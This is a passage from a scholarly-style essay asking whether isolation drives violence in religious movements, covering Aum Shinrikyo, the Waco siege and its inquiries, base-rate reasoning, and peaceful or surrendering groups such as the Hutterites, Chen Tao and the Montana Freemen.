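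Japan's police forces were local, so officers in Tokyo could not search Kamikuishiki, which was in another prefecture, and there was no national investigative agency like the FBI. The National Police Agency reported in 1996 that officers had also known too little about religious groups and the kinds of weapons Aum was making. When residents complained about foul-smelling gas near an Aum building in Tokyo in the summer of 1993, members refused to let the police in. In July 1994, members at Kamikuishiki also refused entry to police and firefighters.

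Caution about religion is only part of the explanation, because police raided an Aum commune in October 1990. Residents of Namino, a village in Kumamoto prefecture, had been in a land dispute with Aum, and officers arrested several leading members. By then Sakamoto had been missing for almost a year. An Aum badge had turned up in his home, but Aum's leaders said that someone had planted it to discredit them. Police did not find the family's remains until one of the killers confessed in 1995.

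After the Matsumoto attack, the police suspected Kono Yoshiyuki, the resident who had raised the alarm and whose wife was in a coma from the gas. The press treated him as guilty. Hirata (2001), a lawyer who campaigned against Aum, writes that a lawyers' group reported Aum to the Kanagawa police in September 1994, six months before the subway attack.

The press had uncovered more in 1989, but only about money and families. A lay member could read all the articles and decide that Aum was demanding but not criminal. By 1991, the Namino raid had won Aum some sympathy, and several scholars of religion and commentators supported it. Asahara was photographed with well-known figures, and Aum's magazines printed their statements of support. These outside sources were independent of Aum, and a lay member may have given them plenty of weight, but they didn't know about the murders either.

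Information passed more easily from members up to the leaders than down from them. Aum's members included about forty serving soldiers and six police officers, and Wessinger thinks some of these soldiers may have warned the leaders about the raid planned for March 1995.

Registration was a weak check on Aum. Mullins explains in *The Political and Legal Response to Aum-Related Violence in Japan* that an unregistered group could still practise its religion and run businesses, but without the tax advantages. Refusing to register Aum in 1989 would therefore not have closed any of its communes. The application may even have done harm, since it gave the leaders a reason to hide Majima's death from officials who could withhold registration but had no means of finding out what went on inside the group. In December 1995, after the arrests, parliament hurriedly revised the law, and Aum lost its registration.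 Mullins adds that later legislation let the authorities monitor the group more closely.

### What drove the escalation

Wessinger counts Aum, like Peoples Temple, as a "fragile" group. She mainly blames Asahara's failure to reach his goals and gives outside opposition less weight than she does for Jonestown. *Violence and New Religious Movements* quotes her view that the pressure on Aum was "hardly extreme". The dates support her, because Majima and Taguchi died before the magazine articles, the victims' society and the election, so none of these can have started the killing.

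Reader (2012) emphasises Aum's retreat from the wider world, its growing paranoia and its members' conviction that an evil society had to be purified through violence. In an earlier work that Wessinger quotes, Reader says that Aum's "closed, communal and hierarchic structure" helped to produce the momentum towards violence. He comes close to claiming that isolation causes escalation, but Aum's retreat came fairly late. In 1988 Asahara was still recruiting in public and promising to prevent a world war by building model villages. The leaders became more hostile to outsiders after they had crimes to hide, so the violence caused part of the isolation. But renunciants were already cutting ties with their families around 1988, and Shimazono thinks Aum had the traits of a closed group from the beginning.

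Shimazono also suggests that Aum turned inward again in late 1992, after a calmer period, because the communes were losing people and a spectacular prophecy would give the remaining members a sense of purpose. He calls this largely conjecture, but the figure of 43 new renunciants in two years is consistent with it.

Lifton's remark about rationalisation explains how disciples who thought of themselves as compassionate could take part, which these explanations leave open. It doesn't explain why Asahara wanted people dead. For the first murders, the simplest answer is that he was afraid of exposure, a motive that doesn't depend on prophecy. The doctrine and the secrecy let him act on that fear repeatedly, because the disciples who knew about the killings had learned to call them salvation, and the members who might have objected never heard of them.

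The motive for the subway attack is disputed. *Violence and New Religious Movements* says that Aum meant to bring about Armageddon instead of waiting for it, whereas Wessinger says that its leaders wanted to head off the police raid. The timing supports Wessinger's account, and so does the target, since the five trains were due to meet at a station beside the National Police Agency's headquarters. But Hirose Kenichi, one of the five attackers, told a court in 1996 that "in the end, we were going to build a kingdom of Aum". The attackers may have understood the attack differently from the man who ordered it.

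## Isolation imposed from outside: the siege of the Branch Davidians

Unlike Aum's members, who turned police away from their communes, the Branch Davidians usually let officials in. Until February 1993 they also had more everyday contact with their neighbours than Aum's renunciants or the residents of Jonestown. During the siege, federal agents controlled most of what went in or came out. The siege is therefore a test of whether isolation makes a group more dangerous, though an imperfect one, because the people inside already had a doctrine of catastrophe, a leader they thought holy and a large store of guns.

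### Mount Carmel before the raid

The Davidians were an offshoot of the Seventh-day Adventist Church, a Protestant denomination that expects Christ to return soon. Victor Houteff, who thought the church had grown too worldly, founded the first Mount Carmel in 1935. Vernon Howell, a 22-year-old carpenter who knew long stretches of the Bible by heart, arrived in 1981. He won control of the group after a feud with George Roden, the son of the previous prophet. In 1990 he renamed himself David Koresh, after King David and Cyrus ("Koresh" in Hebrew), the Persian king who freed the Jews from Babylon.

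Wessinger thinks the Branch Davidians' constant effort to win converts kept them from being isolated before the siege. Recruiters travelled to California, Hawaii, Britain and Australia, and an Australian television crew filmed at Mount Carmel in January 1992. About 130 people belonged to the community in early 1993, a third of them from Britain. Some worked outside it, including a lawyer and a mail carrier, and the group ran a car repair business. Koresh and a follower, Paul Fatta, bought guns to resell at trade shows.

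Koresh also had a record of cooperating with the authorities. After a gunfight with Roden in 1987, he stood trial for attempted murder, and the jury acquitted his co-defendants but could not reach a verdict on him. In 1992, when social workers investigated reports of child abuse, he let them visit three times and interview children in private, and he went to their office to answer questions. That July, a gun dealer called to warn him that an agent was asking about his purchases. Koresh invited the agent to come and see the guns, but the agent refused the phone when the dealer offered it.

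These visits were a weak check on what happened inside. The children denied that anyone had abused them, and the state closed the case for lack of evidence. But Koresh had been sexually abusing girls as young as twelve with their parents' consent, and the girls legally married other men to protect him from prosecution. In 1989 he announced a "New Light", which made every woman in the community his wife, married or not, and required every other man to be celibate. His followers believed that his children would rule in God's kingdom, which gave both parents and children a reason to keep the secret from social workers.

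Koresh's authority rested on a passage in the Book of Revelation about a scroll with seven seals, which only a figure called the Lamb can open. He said that he was the Lamb, and his followers took his skill at explaining the seals as proof. Steve Schneider, his chief lieutenant, told negotiators that he tested Koresh's teaching against the Bible every day and had never found an error. Schneider may well have been sincere, but the test was easy to pass because the Davidians had inherited from Houteff a way of reading in which any line of the Bible could have a second, hidden meaning that referred to them.

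Still, a rival reading of the Bible could sometimes persuade Davidians. Marc Breault, one of Koresh's best recruiters, left in 1989 over the New Light doctrine and Koresh's sexual abuse of underage girls. He moved to Australia and used Bible study to convince followers there that Koresh was a false prophet. By 1993 most of those who doubted Koresh had left, and those who remained agreed with one another more closely than before.

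The group was also preparing to be attacked. It stored dried food and thousands of military ration packs, and it had its own well. Men cut firing slots in the front wall and packed the space behind the plasterboard with cement. Koresh told negotiators they had been getting ready for battle since 1985, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Report to the Deputy Attorney General on the Events at Waco, Texas* (1993), which draws on 950 interviews. Some of the fear had nothing to do with Revelation. The Davidians kept an armed watch in case Roden, who had killed a man with an axe in 1989, came back, according to First Things' *Waco*. Hall, who also stressed the role of opponents at Jonestown, thinks Breault's campaign, which included custody disputes and reports to the police, convinced Koresh in early 1992 that someone would try to take his children, so he prepared to resist.

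### The raid

The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF) became interested in the group in May 1992. KXXV's *Branch Davidian Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms & Explosives timeline*, which reprints the bureau's account, begins with a tip from the sheriff's office about deliveries of inert grenade casings and more than $10,000 worth of guns. Agents suspected Koresh of converting rifles to automatic fire without the required paperwork. Former members warned them that he would never surrender and that a siege would end in mass suicide, as at Jonestown, so the bureau planned a surprise raid with 76 agents.

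On the morning of 28 February Koresh learned that the raid was coming. Robert Rodriguez, an undercover agent who had been attending his Bible studies, hurried out and told the raid's commander that the Davidians knew. The commanders went ahead anyway. Hall suggests they did so partly because calling off the raid would have led to the siege they feared. The U.S. Department of Justice wrote that the agents came under immediate gunfire, while surviving Davidians said the agents fired first. Four agents and five Davidians died, and that afternoon agents shot dead a sixth Davidian who was trying to get home. Koresh was wounded in the side and wrist.

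### Who closed the loop

The FBI took over the next day under Jeffrey Jamar, the head of its San Antonio office. CNN had already broadcast a live interview with Koresh, and the FBI asked the network not to do another, because officials believed uncontrolled access to the media would harm the negotiations. By half past one on 1 March, technicians had cut every telephone line into the building except two, which could reach only the negotiators. When Koresh found out, he said the government would be responsible for the deaths of the children if it did not restore the lines.

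From then on the FBI chose which outsiders the Davidians could hear from, though they could still listen to the radio. It sent in recorded messages from relatives and a video of the children who had left, but it turned down relatives who offered to negotiate in person. The Davidians recorded videos explaining why they were staying, but Wessinger says the FBI kept these from reporters in case they aroused sympathy. On 9 March the Davidians hung out a sheet on which they asked for God's help and said they wanted the press.

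Besides isolating the Davidians, the FBI made conditions in the building more uncomfortable. It cut the electricity for short periods from 9 March and permanently on the night of 12 March. It shone floodlights at the building from 14 March, and on 21 March it began playing loud recordings of dentists' drills, dying rabbits and Tibetan chants, among other sounds. It also used tanks to crush or tow away the Davidians' vehicles.

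| Period | Children who left | Adults who left |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February to 5 March | 21 | 2 |
| 6 to 18 March | 0 | 2 |
| 19 to 23 March | 0 | 10 |
| 24 March to 18 April | 0 | 0 |

The table leaves out two outsiders who slipped into the building during the siege and later left. All 35 Davidians who came out before the final assault did so in the first 24 days.

### Negotiators against tacticians

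Gary Noesner, who coordinated the negotiators, wanted to win the Davidians' trust, while the Hostage Rescue Team, the FBI's armed tactical unit, wanted to make staying inside unbearable. *The Siege of the Branch Davidians at Mount Carmel Center* (Wessinger, 2014) uses leaked FBI logs to trace this conflict. Two FBI profilers, Pete Smerick and Mark Young, wrote memos on 5, 7 and 8 March warning that aggressive moves would confirm Koresh's prophecies. On 9 March, under pressure from their superiors, they wrote another memo recommending ways to break his spirit and his control over his followers.

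The two approaches came into conflict on 12 March. Two adults came out that day, and Schneider promised that Brad Branch, Kevin Whitecliff and Rita Riddle would follow in the morning. That night Jamar had the power cut off to show that the FBI, rather than Koresh, controlled the Davidians' earthly lives. Nobody came out the next day, and the three left about a week later. Some negotiators thought the decision had damaged their credibility, but none of the negotiators whom investigators interviewed after the fire believed it had changed the outcome.

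Jamar had some evidence that pressure worked. On 20 March, after a week of floodlights and no electricity, he and a senior official in Washington agreed that they got better results when they applied pressure, and the next day seven adults came out. But the FBI responded to those departures by clearing away vehicles and turning on the loudspeakers. Schneider passed on a message from Koresh that, because of the music, nobody else would leave. Noesner protested to Jamar, and headquarters removed him.

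Under the new approach, negotiators demanded each day from 25 to 28 March that at least ten people come out by a certain hour or the FBI would act. Nobody came out, and each time armoured vehicles moved in to remove or destroy property. This is fairly strong evidence that the pressure was not working by then, but weaker evidence that patience would have worked, because the people who found it easiest to leave had already gone. Those still inside included Koresh's children, whom he had refused to send out since the first week.

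### Why pressure confirmed the prophecy

Koresh had taught that the last battle would take place in Israel, probably in 1995. The Gulf War of 1991 and the hostility he met in 1992 led him to think it might begin in Texas instead. In a radio message on the day of the raid, he announced that he and his followers were in the Fifth Seal. In that passage of Revelation, the souls of murdered believers ask God how long he will wait to avenge them, and he tells them to rest "for a little season" until others have died as they did. The raid had brought the first deaths, and Koresh's wounds resembled the predicted killing of the Lamb. The siege looked like the waiting period, which left only a second attack to come.

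Suppose that before the raid a member thought Koresh was equally likely to be right or wrong. She also thought there was a 90 per cent chance that the government would attack Mount Carmel if he was right, and a 10 per cent chance if he was wrong. After the attack she should be 90 per cent sure that he was right. In the earlier example from Heaven's Gate, a believer learned nothing from ridicule, because she expected outsiders to laugh whether or not the group was right. Tanks were much stronger evidence because governments rarely send them to a church.

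Her reasoning overlooked that the prophecy had helped to cause the attack. The Davidians bought guns partly because they expected Babylon to come for them, and the guns led the ATF to raid them. If she had thought the government had a 60 per cent chance of raiding any group with such an arsenal, the raid would have raised her confidence only from 50 to 60 per cent. Someone outside the group might have pointed this out, but she could talk only to other believers and to negotiators whose colleagues were driving the tanks.

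Ruth Riddle, who escaped the fire, later said that the people inside had grown closer during the siege and that events had made Koresh's teaching clearer. Survivors who kept their faith had reason to remember it that way, but her account matches what the profilers had predicted in early March, before anyone knew how the siege would end.

### Answering Koresh from the Bible

Koresh told negotiators that he would surrender if they or some preacher could prove him wrong about the seals, but that he would not listen to anyone who knew less about them than he did. The FBI never tested this offer directly. Phillip Arnold, a scholar of religion in Houston, offered on 7 March to interpret Koresh's language, and an FBI spokesman replied that nobody could understand what Koresh was saying. On 15 March Schneider heard Arnold discussing the Bible on the radio and asked to have him talk with Koresh. Schneider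 said that if Arnold could show from scripture that the Davidians should leave, they would go whether Koresh agreed or not. The FBI refused. That day the negotiators adopted a policy of not listening to any more "Bible babble".

But four days later the FBI sent in a recording of Arnold's broadcast. On 1 April Arnold and another scholar, James Tabor, went on a radio programme they knew the Davidians followed. They accepted that Revelation was true and that the seals mattered, and disputed only the timing. They argued that the "little season" of the Fifth Seal would last years rather than weeks, so God did not require anyone to die at Mount Carmel that spring. They also discussed the angel in Revelation 10 who holds a little book, and argued that Koresh had to come out to spread his message. Koresh's lawyer, Dick DeGuerin, took a tape of the discussion into the building on 4 April.

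On 14 April, the day after Passover ended, Koresh sent out a letter saying that God had at last allowed him to write down the meaning of the seven seals. Once Arnold and Tabor had copies, he wrote, "I will come out and then you can do your thing with this beast." Negotiators recorded the Davidians cheering at the news. Two days later Koresh said he had finished the First Seal. When a negotiator pressed him on whether he would really leave, he answered that he had never intended to die there.

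There was good reason to doubt Koresh. On 2 March he had promised to surrender if radio stations broadcast his sermon. They did, and he then announced that God had told him to wait. One person who had left later told investigators that the surrender was a trick and that the people carrying Koresh out had planned to blow themselves up. DeGuerin complained on 31 March that whenever he settled one issue, Koresh raised another. The letter set no date, and Koresh believed that God could give him new orders at any time, so no promise he made could bind him.

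But some evidence supported this promise. The Davidians kept asking for a battery-powered word processor, which the FBI delivered on the evening of 18 April, and when Riddle escaped the next day she was carrying a disk with Koresh's commentary on the First Seal. Wessinger estimates that at this pace Koresh would have finished in about twelve more days. He had also signed a contract with DeGuerin to defend him in court. Most importantly, he had found a biblical reason to leave, which he had lacked in March. This does not prove that he would have come out, but the FBI could have tested his promise by waiting two weeks.

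Arnold and Tabor provided an unusual external check on the Davidians. They persuaded Koresh to change his plan because they did not challenge his doctrine or authority. Breault used the same Bible to argue that Koresh was not a prophet, and he persuaded followers in Australia but never Koresh himself.

Attorney General Janet Reno, who had to approve any assault, may not have known about the letter. On 15 April Byron Sage, a leading negotiator, told a senior Justice Department official that the talks were at an impasse. Sage later testified that he remembered the FBI receiving Koresh's plan after that conversation. The FBI logs that Wessinger examined contain entries about the plan dated 14 April. Wessinger also holds that nobody told Reno about it. On 17 April Reno approved the use of tear gas.

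### The fire and the inquiries

The FBI planned to put the gas in gradually over 48 hours, and to speed up if the Davidians fired on the tanks. The assault began at six in the morning on 19 April, and agents said the Davidians did fire. The adults had gas masks but the children had none. A tank cut the telephone line early in the assault. From 9:44 a Davidian stood outside signalling that the group wanted it repaired so they could report how Koresh's writing was going, but the FBI never repaired it. Shortly after noon the building caught fire in several places. Nine people escaped.

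The U.S. Department of Justice concluded that Davidians started fires at three locations at about 12:07, and that an FBI observer saw a man lighting one of them. Edward Dennis, a former senior official who evaluated the department's conduct, called the fire mass suicide, mass murder or both. According to the Los Angeles Times (1993), he blamed Koresh, who he believed had set out to "choreograph his own death", and praised the FBI's restraint.

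That did not settle the matter, partly because the government had hidden its use of pyrotechnic tear gas rounds, which burn as they release the gas. In August 1999 officials admitted that an agent had fired three of them, and Reno appointed John Danforth as special counsel. According to Frontline, the American television documentary series, he found that the agent had aimed the rounds at a concrete pit 75 feet from the living quarters and that they did not start the fire. He thought the long silence about them was at best a mishandling of evidence and at worst a criminal attempt to hide the truth. Danforth's *Danforth Report Transmittal Letter to Deputy Attorney General* (2000) reaffirmed his conclusions in November 2000. His *Interim Report to the Deputy Attorney General* (2000) explains that he was looking for "bad acts" by government agents, not bad judgment. His inquiry therefore bears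 on whether agents killed the Davidians deliberately, but it doesn't answer the profilers' complaint that the FBI was handling them badly.

Scholars who have studied the siege tend to be more critical of the government. Writing in 2000, Wessinger thought the cause of the fire was unclear, because the flames appeared where tanks were demolishing the building and survivors blamed overturned lanterns. After listening to the FBI's surveillance tapes, Arnold thought that Davidians, relying on verses in Nahum and Zechariah, might have lit fires to fight off the tanks rather than to kill themselves. Hall noted that people died in different parts of the building, some from fire and others from gunshots, with none of the collective ritual of Jonestown. A retired army colonel who had worked with the FBI at Waco said in 1999 that he had listened through devices in the building and heard Koresh give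 the order to light the fire, but no such recording has become public.

Most of the disagreement about responsibility would remain even if Davidians lit every fire. Dennis held Koresh responsible because he thought Koresh had planned the blaze in advance. Wessinger, who classes the Davidians as an "assaulted" group, replies that there would have been no fire without the tanks. She also reads the logs as showing that FBI officials expected a fire. On 9 April an agent in Waco told headquarters that Jamar and the tactical commander had decided not to plan for fighting one. The FBI took a different approach in 1996, when it consulted Wessinger and other scholars during its standoff with the Montana Freemen.

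Koresh chose not to send out the remaining children, though he could have done so on any day of the siege. The FBI could have kept its tanks in place for another two weeks. Breault, who had done more than anyone to draw the authorities to Mount Carmel, blamed both sides. He said he had repeatedly advised the ATF to lure Koresh away from the building and arrest him without force.

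## Does isolation cause violence? Groups that killed and groups that did not

The siege at Waco cut off the Branch Davidians and made them more confident in Koresh, but we cannot estimate from one siege how often isolation ends in deaths. We cannot estimate it from the four groups together either, because a list of disasters leaves out every isolated group that lived quietly.

An invented example shows why researchers also need to study the groups that did not kill. Suppose a country has 1,000 new religious movements, 20 of them end in killing, and 18 of those 20 were isolated. If only 100 of the 1,000 were isolated, then 18 per cent of isolated groups killed, compared with about 0.2 per cent of the rest, and isolation is a serious warning sign. If 900 were isolated, then 2 per cent of both isolated and other groups killed, so isolation makes no difference. A researcher who studied only the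 20 violent groups would find that 18 were isolated in either case.

### How rare the deaths are

According to *New Religious Movements*, an encyclopedia entry on violence, more than 2,000 religious groups operate in the United States, half of them founded since 1960. Since the 1970s, fewer than two dozen groups have been involved in killings or suicides with more than one death. That is roughly 1 per cent of all the groups, or 2 per cent if we count only the newer ones. These percentages are rough because the 2,000 groups all existed at the same time, while the violent cases accumulated over some thirty years. Including the peaceful groups that disappeared in those years would lower the rate.

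The same entry points out that members of new religions have often been the victims of abductions, armed attacks and provocative police action, and have nearly always responded by going to court. Press coverage makes violence by new religions look more common than it is. Reporters tend to mention a killer's religion when it is unfamiliar, and give more space to rumours of a coming mass suicide than to the news that none took place.

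Robbins (2002), in *Sources of Volatility in Religious Movements*, notes that the groups that ended in extreme violence share certain features, but that many peaceful groups also have these features, and even some of the same combinations of them. He thinks the most we can say is that an apocalyptic outlook, a charismatic leader or a "totalistic" environment may be necessary for the most spectacular violence, but not sufficient.

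Taylor and Struve, two US Air Force officers, tried to quantify these features in their master's thesis, *Triggers of Violence in New Religious Movements* (2012). They knew that Melton and the sociologist David Bromley had advised against using mathematical methods for this problem. They took groups from two university databases and scored each from 0 to 5 on ten attributes. Eight of the groups were violent, and the published averages imply that 44 were not. Isolation averaged 3.6 in the violent groups and 0.75 in the others. State repression averaged 1.75 in the violent groups and 0.93 in the others, but this difference was not statistically significant.

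The gap in isolation scores is large, but Taylor and Struve assigned the scores themselves, knowing which groups had killed. They gave the Branch Davidians the maximum for isolation, although the group had plenty of outside contact before the siege, and only 2 for repression. Their strongest predictor, the "dramatic denouement", is a climax in which a group acts out violently, so it is nearly the same as the violence it is meant to predict. They also left out religious sects and anything from before 1945, which excluded most of the enclosed communities that have lasted for generations.

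They then looked for groups with similar scores and found a cluster of seven violent and six peaceful ones. From this they concluded that a new group in the cluster would have about a 50 per cent chance of turning violent. That figure is far too high, because violent groups made up a much larger share of their sample than of the real population. The cluster included seven of the eight violent groups in the sample and six of the 44 peaceful ones. At those rates, among 1,000 groups of which ten were violent, the cluster would include about nine violent groups and 135 peaceful ones. Only about 6 per cent of the groups in it would be violent, so police who relied on it would watch about fifteen peaceful groups for each violent one.

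### Enclosed communities that lasted

The Hutterites, a Protestant group that began in the sixteenth century, live in farming colonies on the plains of Canada and the northern United States. They own their property in common, speak a German dialect among themselves and see the outside world as sinful. Anyone who leaves gives up a home, a livelihood and daily contact with family. They have also faced persecution. During the First World War the US Army imprisoned Hutterite men who refused to serve, and two of them died. Most of the colonies responded by moving to Canada.

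The Hutterites have been isolated, hard to leave and faced with hostile authorities, yet they have killed nobody. Pacifism is part of the explanation. Another part may be that their doctrine is hard to change, since ministers traditionally read out seventeenth-century sermons instead of composing their own. In the model of a leader who always stays one step ahead of his followers, escalation happens because the leader keeps taking new positions, which is difficult for a minister who reads out fixed sermons.

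Monasteries have controlled information as strictly as Jonestown did, at least on paper. The Rule of St Benedict, which has governed Catholic monks since the sixth century, forbids a monk to receive letters without the abbot's permission or, after a journey, to tell the others what he saw or heard outside. But the Rule also leaves the abbot open to some outside correction. If a visiting monk makes a reasonable criticism, the abbot should consider whether God sent him for that purpose. If the monks elect an abbot who goes along with their vices, the local bishop or neighbouring abbots should step in, whereas Jones had nobody above him who could do so.

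Heaven's Gate practised silence, celibacy and strict routines, all of which are common in monasteries. Wessinger argues that Hindu and Buddhist societies support people who renounce the world, and that such people seldom kill themselves for religious reasons. American society gave Applewhite's followers no such support.

Isolation can even help a community to last. In *Commitment and Community* (1972), the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter compared thirty American communes founded between 1780 and 1860. Nine survived for at least 25 years, which she counted as success. These nine were more likely than the others to have customs that set members apart from outsiders, such as distinctive clothing or a language of their own. Kanter measured survival, though, and a community with bad ideas can also last a long time.

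One of the nine, the Harmony Society, looked much like Heaven's Gate. Its members expected Christ to return within their lifetimes, gave up sex and private property, and followed a single prophet, George Rapp, until he died in 1847. Christ did not come, and the society dwindled and dissolved in the early twentieth century without violence. Its large businesses kept members busy while they waited. More importantly, they expected Christ to come to them, whereas Applewhite's followers came to believe they had to leave their bodies to reach heaven.

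These peaceful cases are a selected sample too, because we remember communities that lasted. An enclosed group that broke up over internal conflict in its third year would probably be forgotten. But a few peaceful cases still show that isolation alone is not enough to cause killing.

### Chen Tao and the Montana Freemen

Two groups went through a crisis in the 1990s and their members survived. One was Chen Tao, a Taiwanese group that moved to Garland, Texas, to meet God. Its leader, Teacher Chen, announced that God would appear on television at midnight on 25 March 1998 and in person at a house in Garland on 31 March. He also taught that nuclear war would come in 1999, that flying saucers would rescue believers, and that devils possessed 90 per cent of people in East Asia. Reporters speculated about mass suicide.

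When God did not appear on television, Chen told the reporters to treat his other prediction as nonsense. On 31 March he explained that God was present in everyone there, so people could meet God by shaking their own hands. He offered to let his followers stone or crucify him, and they declined. By May about half of the followers had gone back to Taiwan because of visa problems. The rest had moved with him to New York State to wait for the saucers, which didn't come either. The group faded away without violence.

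Wessinger gives several reasons why Chen Tao stayed peaceful. Its book condemned suicide as a sin that a person would go on repeating in later lives. The Garland police consulted Lonnie Kliever, a scholar of religion, and helped him observe and interview the group. The local newspaper's religion reporter interviewed believers respectfully. Chen had also left himself a way out by saying in advance that a failure on 25 March would cancel the prediction for the 31st. Wessinger adds that Chen did not speak English, which may have kept him from feeling that the press was persecuting him. If so, being cut off from some of what outsiders said helped keep the group peaceful.

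The Montana Freemen were armed and wanted to start a second American Revolution. They followed Christian Identity, a belief that white people are the true Israelites, and many of them thought Jews were the children of Satan. In 1996 the FBI surrounded them for 81 days on a property they called Justus Township. The siege lasted thirty days longer than the one at Waco, and nobody died. FBI agents kept their distance and consulted scholars, including Wessinger and Arnold, one of the two men who had got through to Koresh by discussing the Bible. Arnold spent four days with the negotiators in Montana, and Wessinger thinks Arnold helped bring out a couple and two young girls. The agents then offered the rest terms that let them continue their fight in the federal courts.

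This case is weaker evidence about isolation than it seems, because the Freemen were surrounded but not cut off from news. Wessinger reports that they were in constant contact with the outside through electronic media and interpreted what they learned in light of their own beliefs. This information had little influence on them. Unlike the Davidians, they had no single prophet, and their siege did not begin with a gun battle. Wessinger also had a stake in the result, because she was one of the advisers whose approach worked. But the outcome shows that an armed group with a violent doctrine can surrender peacefully when outsiders leave it something to hope for.

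### Shakahola

The largest recent case comes from Kenya. Paul Mackenzie, a preacher from the coastal town of Malindi, closed his church in 2019, and many of his followers moved with him to Shakahola, a remote forest. From April 2023 investigators dug up more than 400 bodies there. Survivors and relatives said that Mackenzie had taught people to starve themselves to meet Jesus before the world ended. Post-mortem examinations showed that most of the dead had starved, but that some, including children, had been strangled, suffocated or beaten. In early 2024 prosecutors charged him and dozens of others with crimes including manslaughter, terrorism and the murder of 191 children. Mackenzie denied the charges.

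Mackenzie was preaching against schools and hospitals in Malindi, and the police had arrested him several times before 2023, so the doctrine was dangerous before his followers moved to Shakahola forest. The move took the children away from the people most likely to notice that they were starving, such as teachers, nurses and neighbours. Relatives still raised the alarm, and a committee of Kenya's Senate later criticised the police and the courts for failing to stop Mackenzie earlier. Shakahola is probably the clearest example of isolation removing protection, but the children there also had no say, as at Jonestown.

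### Causes inside the group and outside it

Scholars disagree about how much to blame a group for violence and how much to blame the people around it. *New Religious Movements* describes three models. The psychiatrist Marc Galanter attributes violence mostly to causes within the group: isolation, a grandiose and paranoid leader, and total control over members. The only outside cause he includes is government mismanagement, by which he means doing too little. He thinks isolation is dangerous because a group that hears no reaction to its actions has only its own account of events.

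Hall, whose work on Jonestown stresses the role of the Temple's opponents, developed a second model with Philip Schuyler and Sylvaine Trinh. They agree that apocalyptic belief, strict control and isolation can make a group prone to violence, but they think conflict with outsiders triggers the violence. The conflict can escalate into a war between the group and its opponents, or the group can escape it through collective suicide.

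Bromley describes a conflict that grows in stages and that either side can push to the final stage. Most conflicts stop early, because each side can argue, compromise or retreat. In the few that continue, each side comes to see the other as dangerous, acts in secret and loses the third parties who might have mediated. Each may then decide that the two cannot coexist. This applies to governments as well as sects, since FBI officials at Waco also turned away people who offered to mediate.

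The history of the Mormons shows how isolation and outside threats interact. In 1838 the governor of Missouri ordered them driven out or exterminated, and a militia killed eighteen of them at Shoal Creek. Wessinger observes that they were lucky to have a frontier to move to, and that distance from their enemies let them build their own society. But in 1857, when the settlers expected a federal army to invade Utah, Mormon militiamen killed about 120 emigrants passing through Mountain Meadows. The distance that had protected the Mormons also made it harder to check rumours about strangers.

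Wessinger's categories depend on who starts the violence and why. Her central term, "ultimate concern", comes from the theologian Paul Tillich and means the goal that matters most to a group. A fragile group, like the one at Jonestown, starts the violence to save an ultimate concern that seems to be failing. An assaulted group is attacked by outsiders who think it is dangerous. A revolutionary group believes it must use violence to overthrow a persecuting government.

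| Group | Category | Wessinger's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Peoples Temple | Fragile | Jones's decline, defections and opponents threatened the community |
| Heaven's Gate | Fragile | The leaders had promised a bodily change that did not happen |
| Aum Shinrikyo | Fragile | Asahara had set impossible targets and staked his status on prophecy |
| Branch Davidians | Assaulted | Federal agents attacked twice, and each attack confirmed the prophecy |
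| Montana Freemen | Revolutionary | They aimed to overthrow the federal government |

Wessinger treats the categories as points on a continuum that a group can move along. Aum had revolutionary plans and was making weapons to carry them out, but she calls it fragile because its actual killings protected the leader and his goals. The distinction is useful to anyone who has to deal with such a group, because pressure that might contain a revolutionary group could push a fragile one into violence. It is less useful for prediction, because many religious groups have failing leaders and feel that the world is against them, and we usually find out which were fragile in Wessinger's sense only after they have killed.

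She lists isolation as one of thirteen warning signs. She worries when a group lives apart and its leader controls the news, so that members hear no other interpretation of events. She finds this at Jonestown, in Aum's communes and in Heaven's Gate. Three of her four reassuring signs involve contact with outsiders: answering their questions, taking part in the local community and looking for converts. The Davidians did all three to some extent, which is consistent with her view that their deaths had mainly outside causes.

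*Violence and New Religious Movements*, by Connah, tries to explain violence without choosing between internal and external causes. Connah argues that we should pay more attention to perceived pressure, meaning how threatened a group feels, because outside events trigger the feeling, which then affects the group from within. At Jonestown and in Aum, the leaders' promises kept failing, which caused cognitive dissonance, and the sense that enemies were closing in made the failures urgent. Violence then offered a way to make the prophecy come true. Connah also counts actual pressure from police, relatives and the press as a cause.

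The idea explains why Aum's leaders felt besieged when Wessinger thought the pressure on them was mild. It also gives isolation a clear role, because a group with no trusted outside contacts cannot easily find out that a threat is smaller than it looks. Jonestown's residents, for example, waited for an army that had not been sent. But nobody measured how threatened these groups felt before they killed, so we infer the feeling largely from the violence it is supposed to explain. Connah discusses only two groups, both of which killed, and accepts that other movements face similar problems without turning violent. The argument also relies on Festinger's account of failed prophecy, which Kelly has since undermined.

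### The dispute over brainwashing

The popular explanation for all these deaths is that leaders isolated and brainwashed their members. If that were right, isolation would be a direct cause, because it would instill the deadly beliefs. *Beyond Brainwashing* (Moore, 2018) traces such theories of cult violence from the 1960s onwards and ends by citing the harassment of religious minorities, by governments and others, as a reason to reconsider the old fears.

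Wessinger rejects the brainwashing theory for reasons besides these groups' high turnover. Armies, boarding schools and churches also shape people's beliefs, but we do not usually call that brainwashing. The theory gives former members an excuse and lets everyone else avoid asking what the group offered them. Recruiting also fails more often than it succeeds. The sociologist Eileen Barker found that in Britain, about nine in ten people who attended introductory workshops of the Unification Church (the "Moonies") did not join.

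Wessinger's best evidence comes from Aum, which tried something close to brainwashing. It confined people who wanted to leave, drugged them and played them recordings for long periods, but according to her this never turned an unbeliever into a believer. The same recordings seemed to work on people who chose to listen to them. The accounts come mostly from people who escaped, and anyone the treatment did convert had less reason to describe it to a reporter or a court. Even so, forced isolation seems to be a poor way to create belief, though it is an effective way to stop people from leaving.

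Scholars who defend the concept of brainwashing have a point about why members stay. Benjamin Zablocki, a sociologist who complained that his colleagues had blacklisted the concept, was mainly interested in why leaving is so hard. Wessinger borrows his term "exit costs", so the two sides disagree less than the word "brainwashing" suggests. She may also overstate how freely members chose. She writes that there is no evidence that anyone forced able-bodied adults to take the poison at Jonestown, but at least one survivor described force.

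### Sufficient, necessary or a missing brake

Isolation is not enough to cause violence. Hutterites, monks and Harmonists lived apart for generations without killing anyone. The early settlers at Jonestown also lived in isolation for a while before the killings there.

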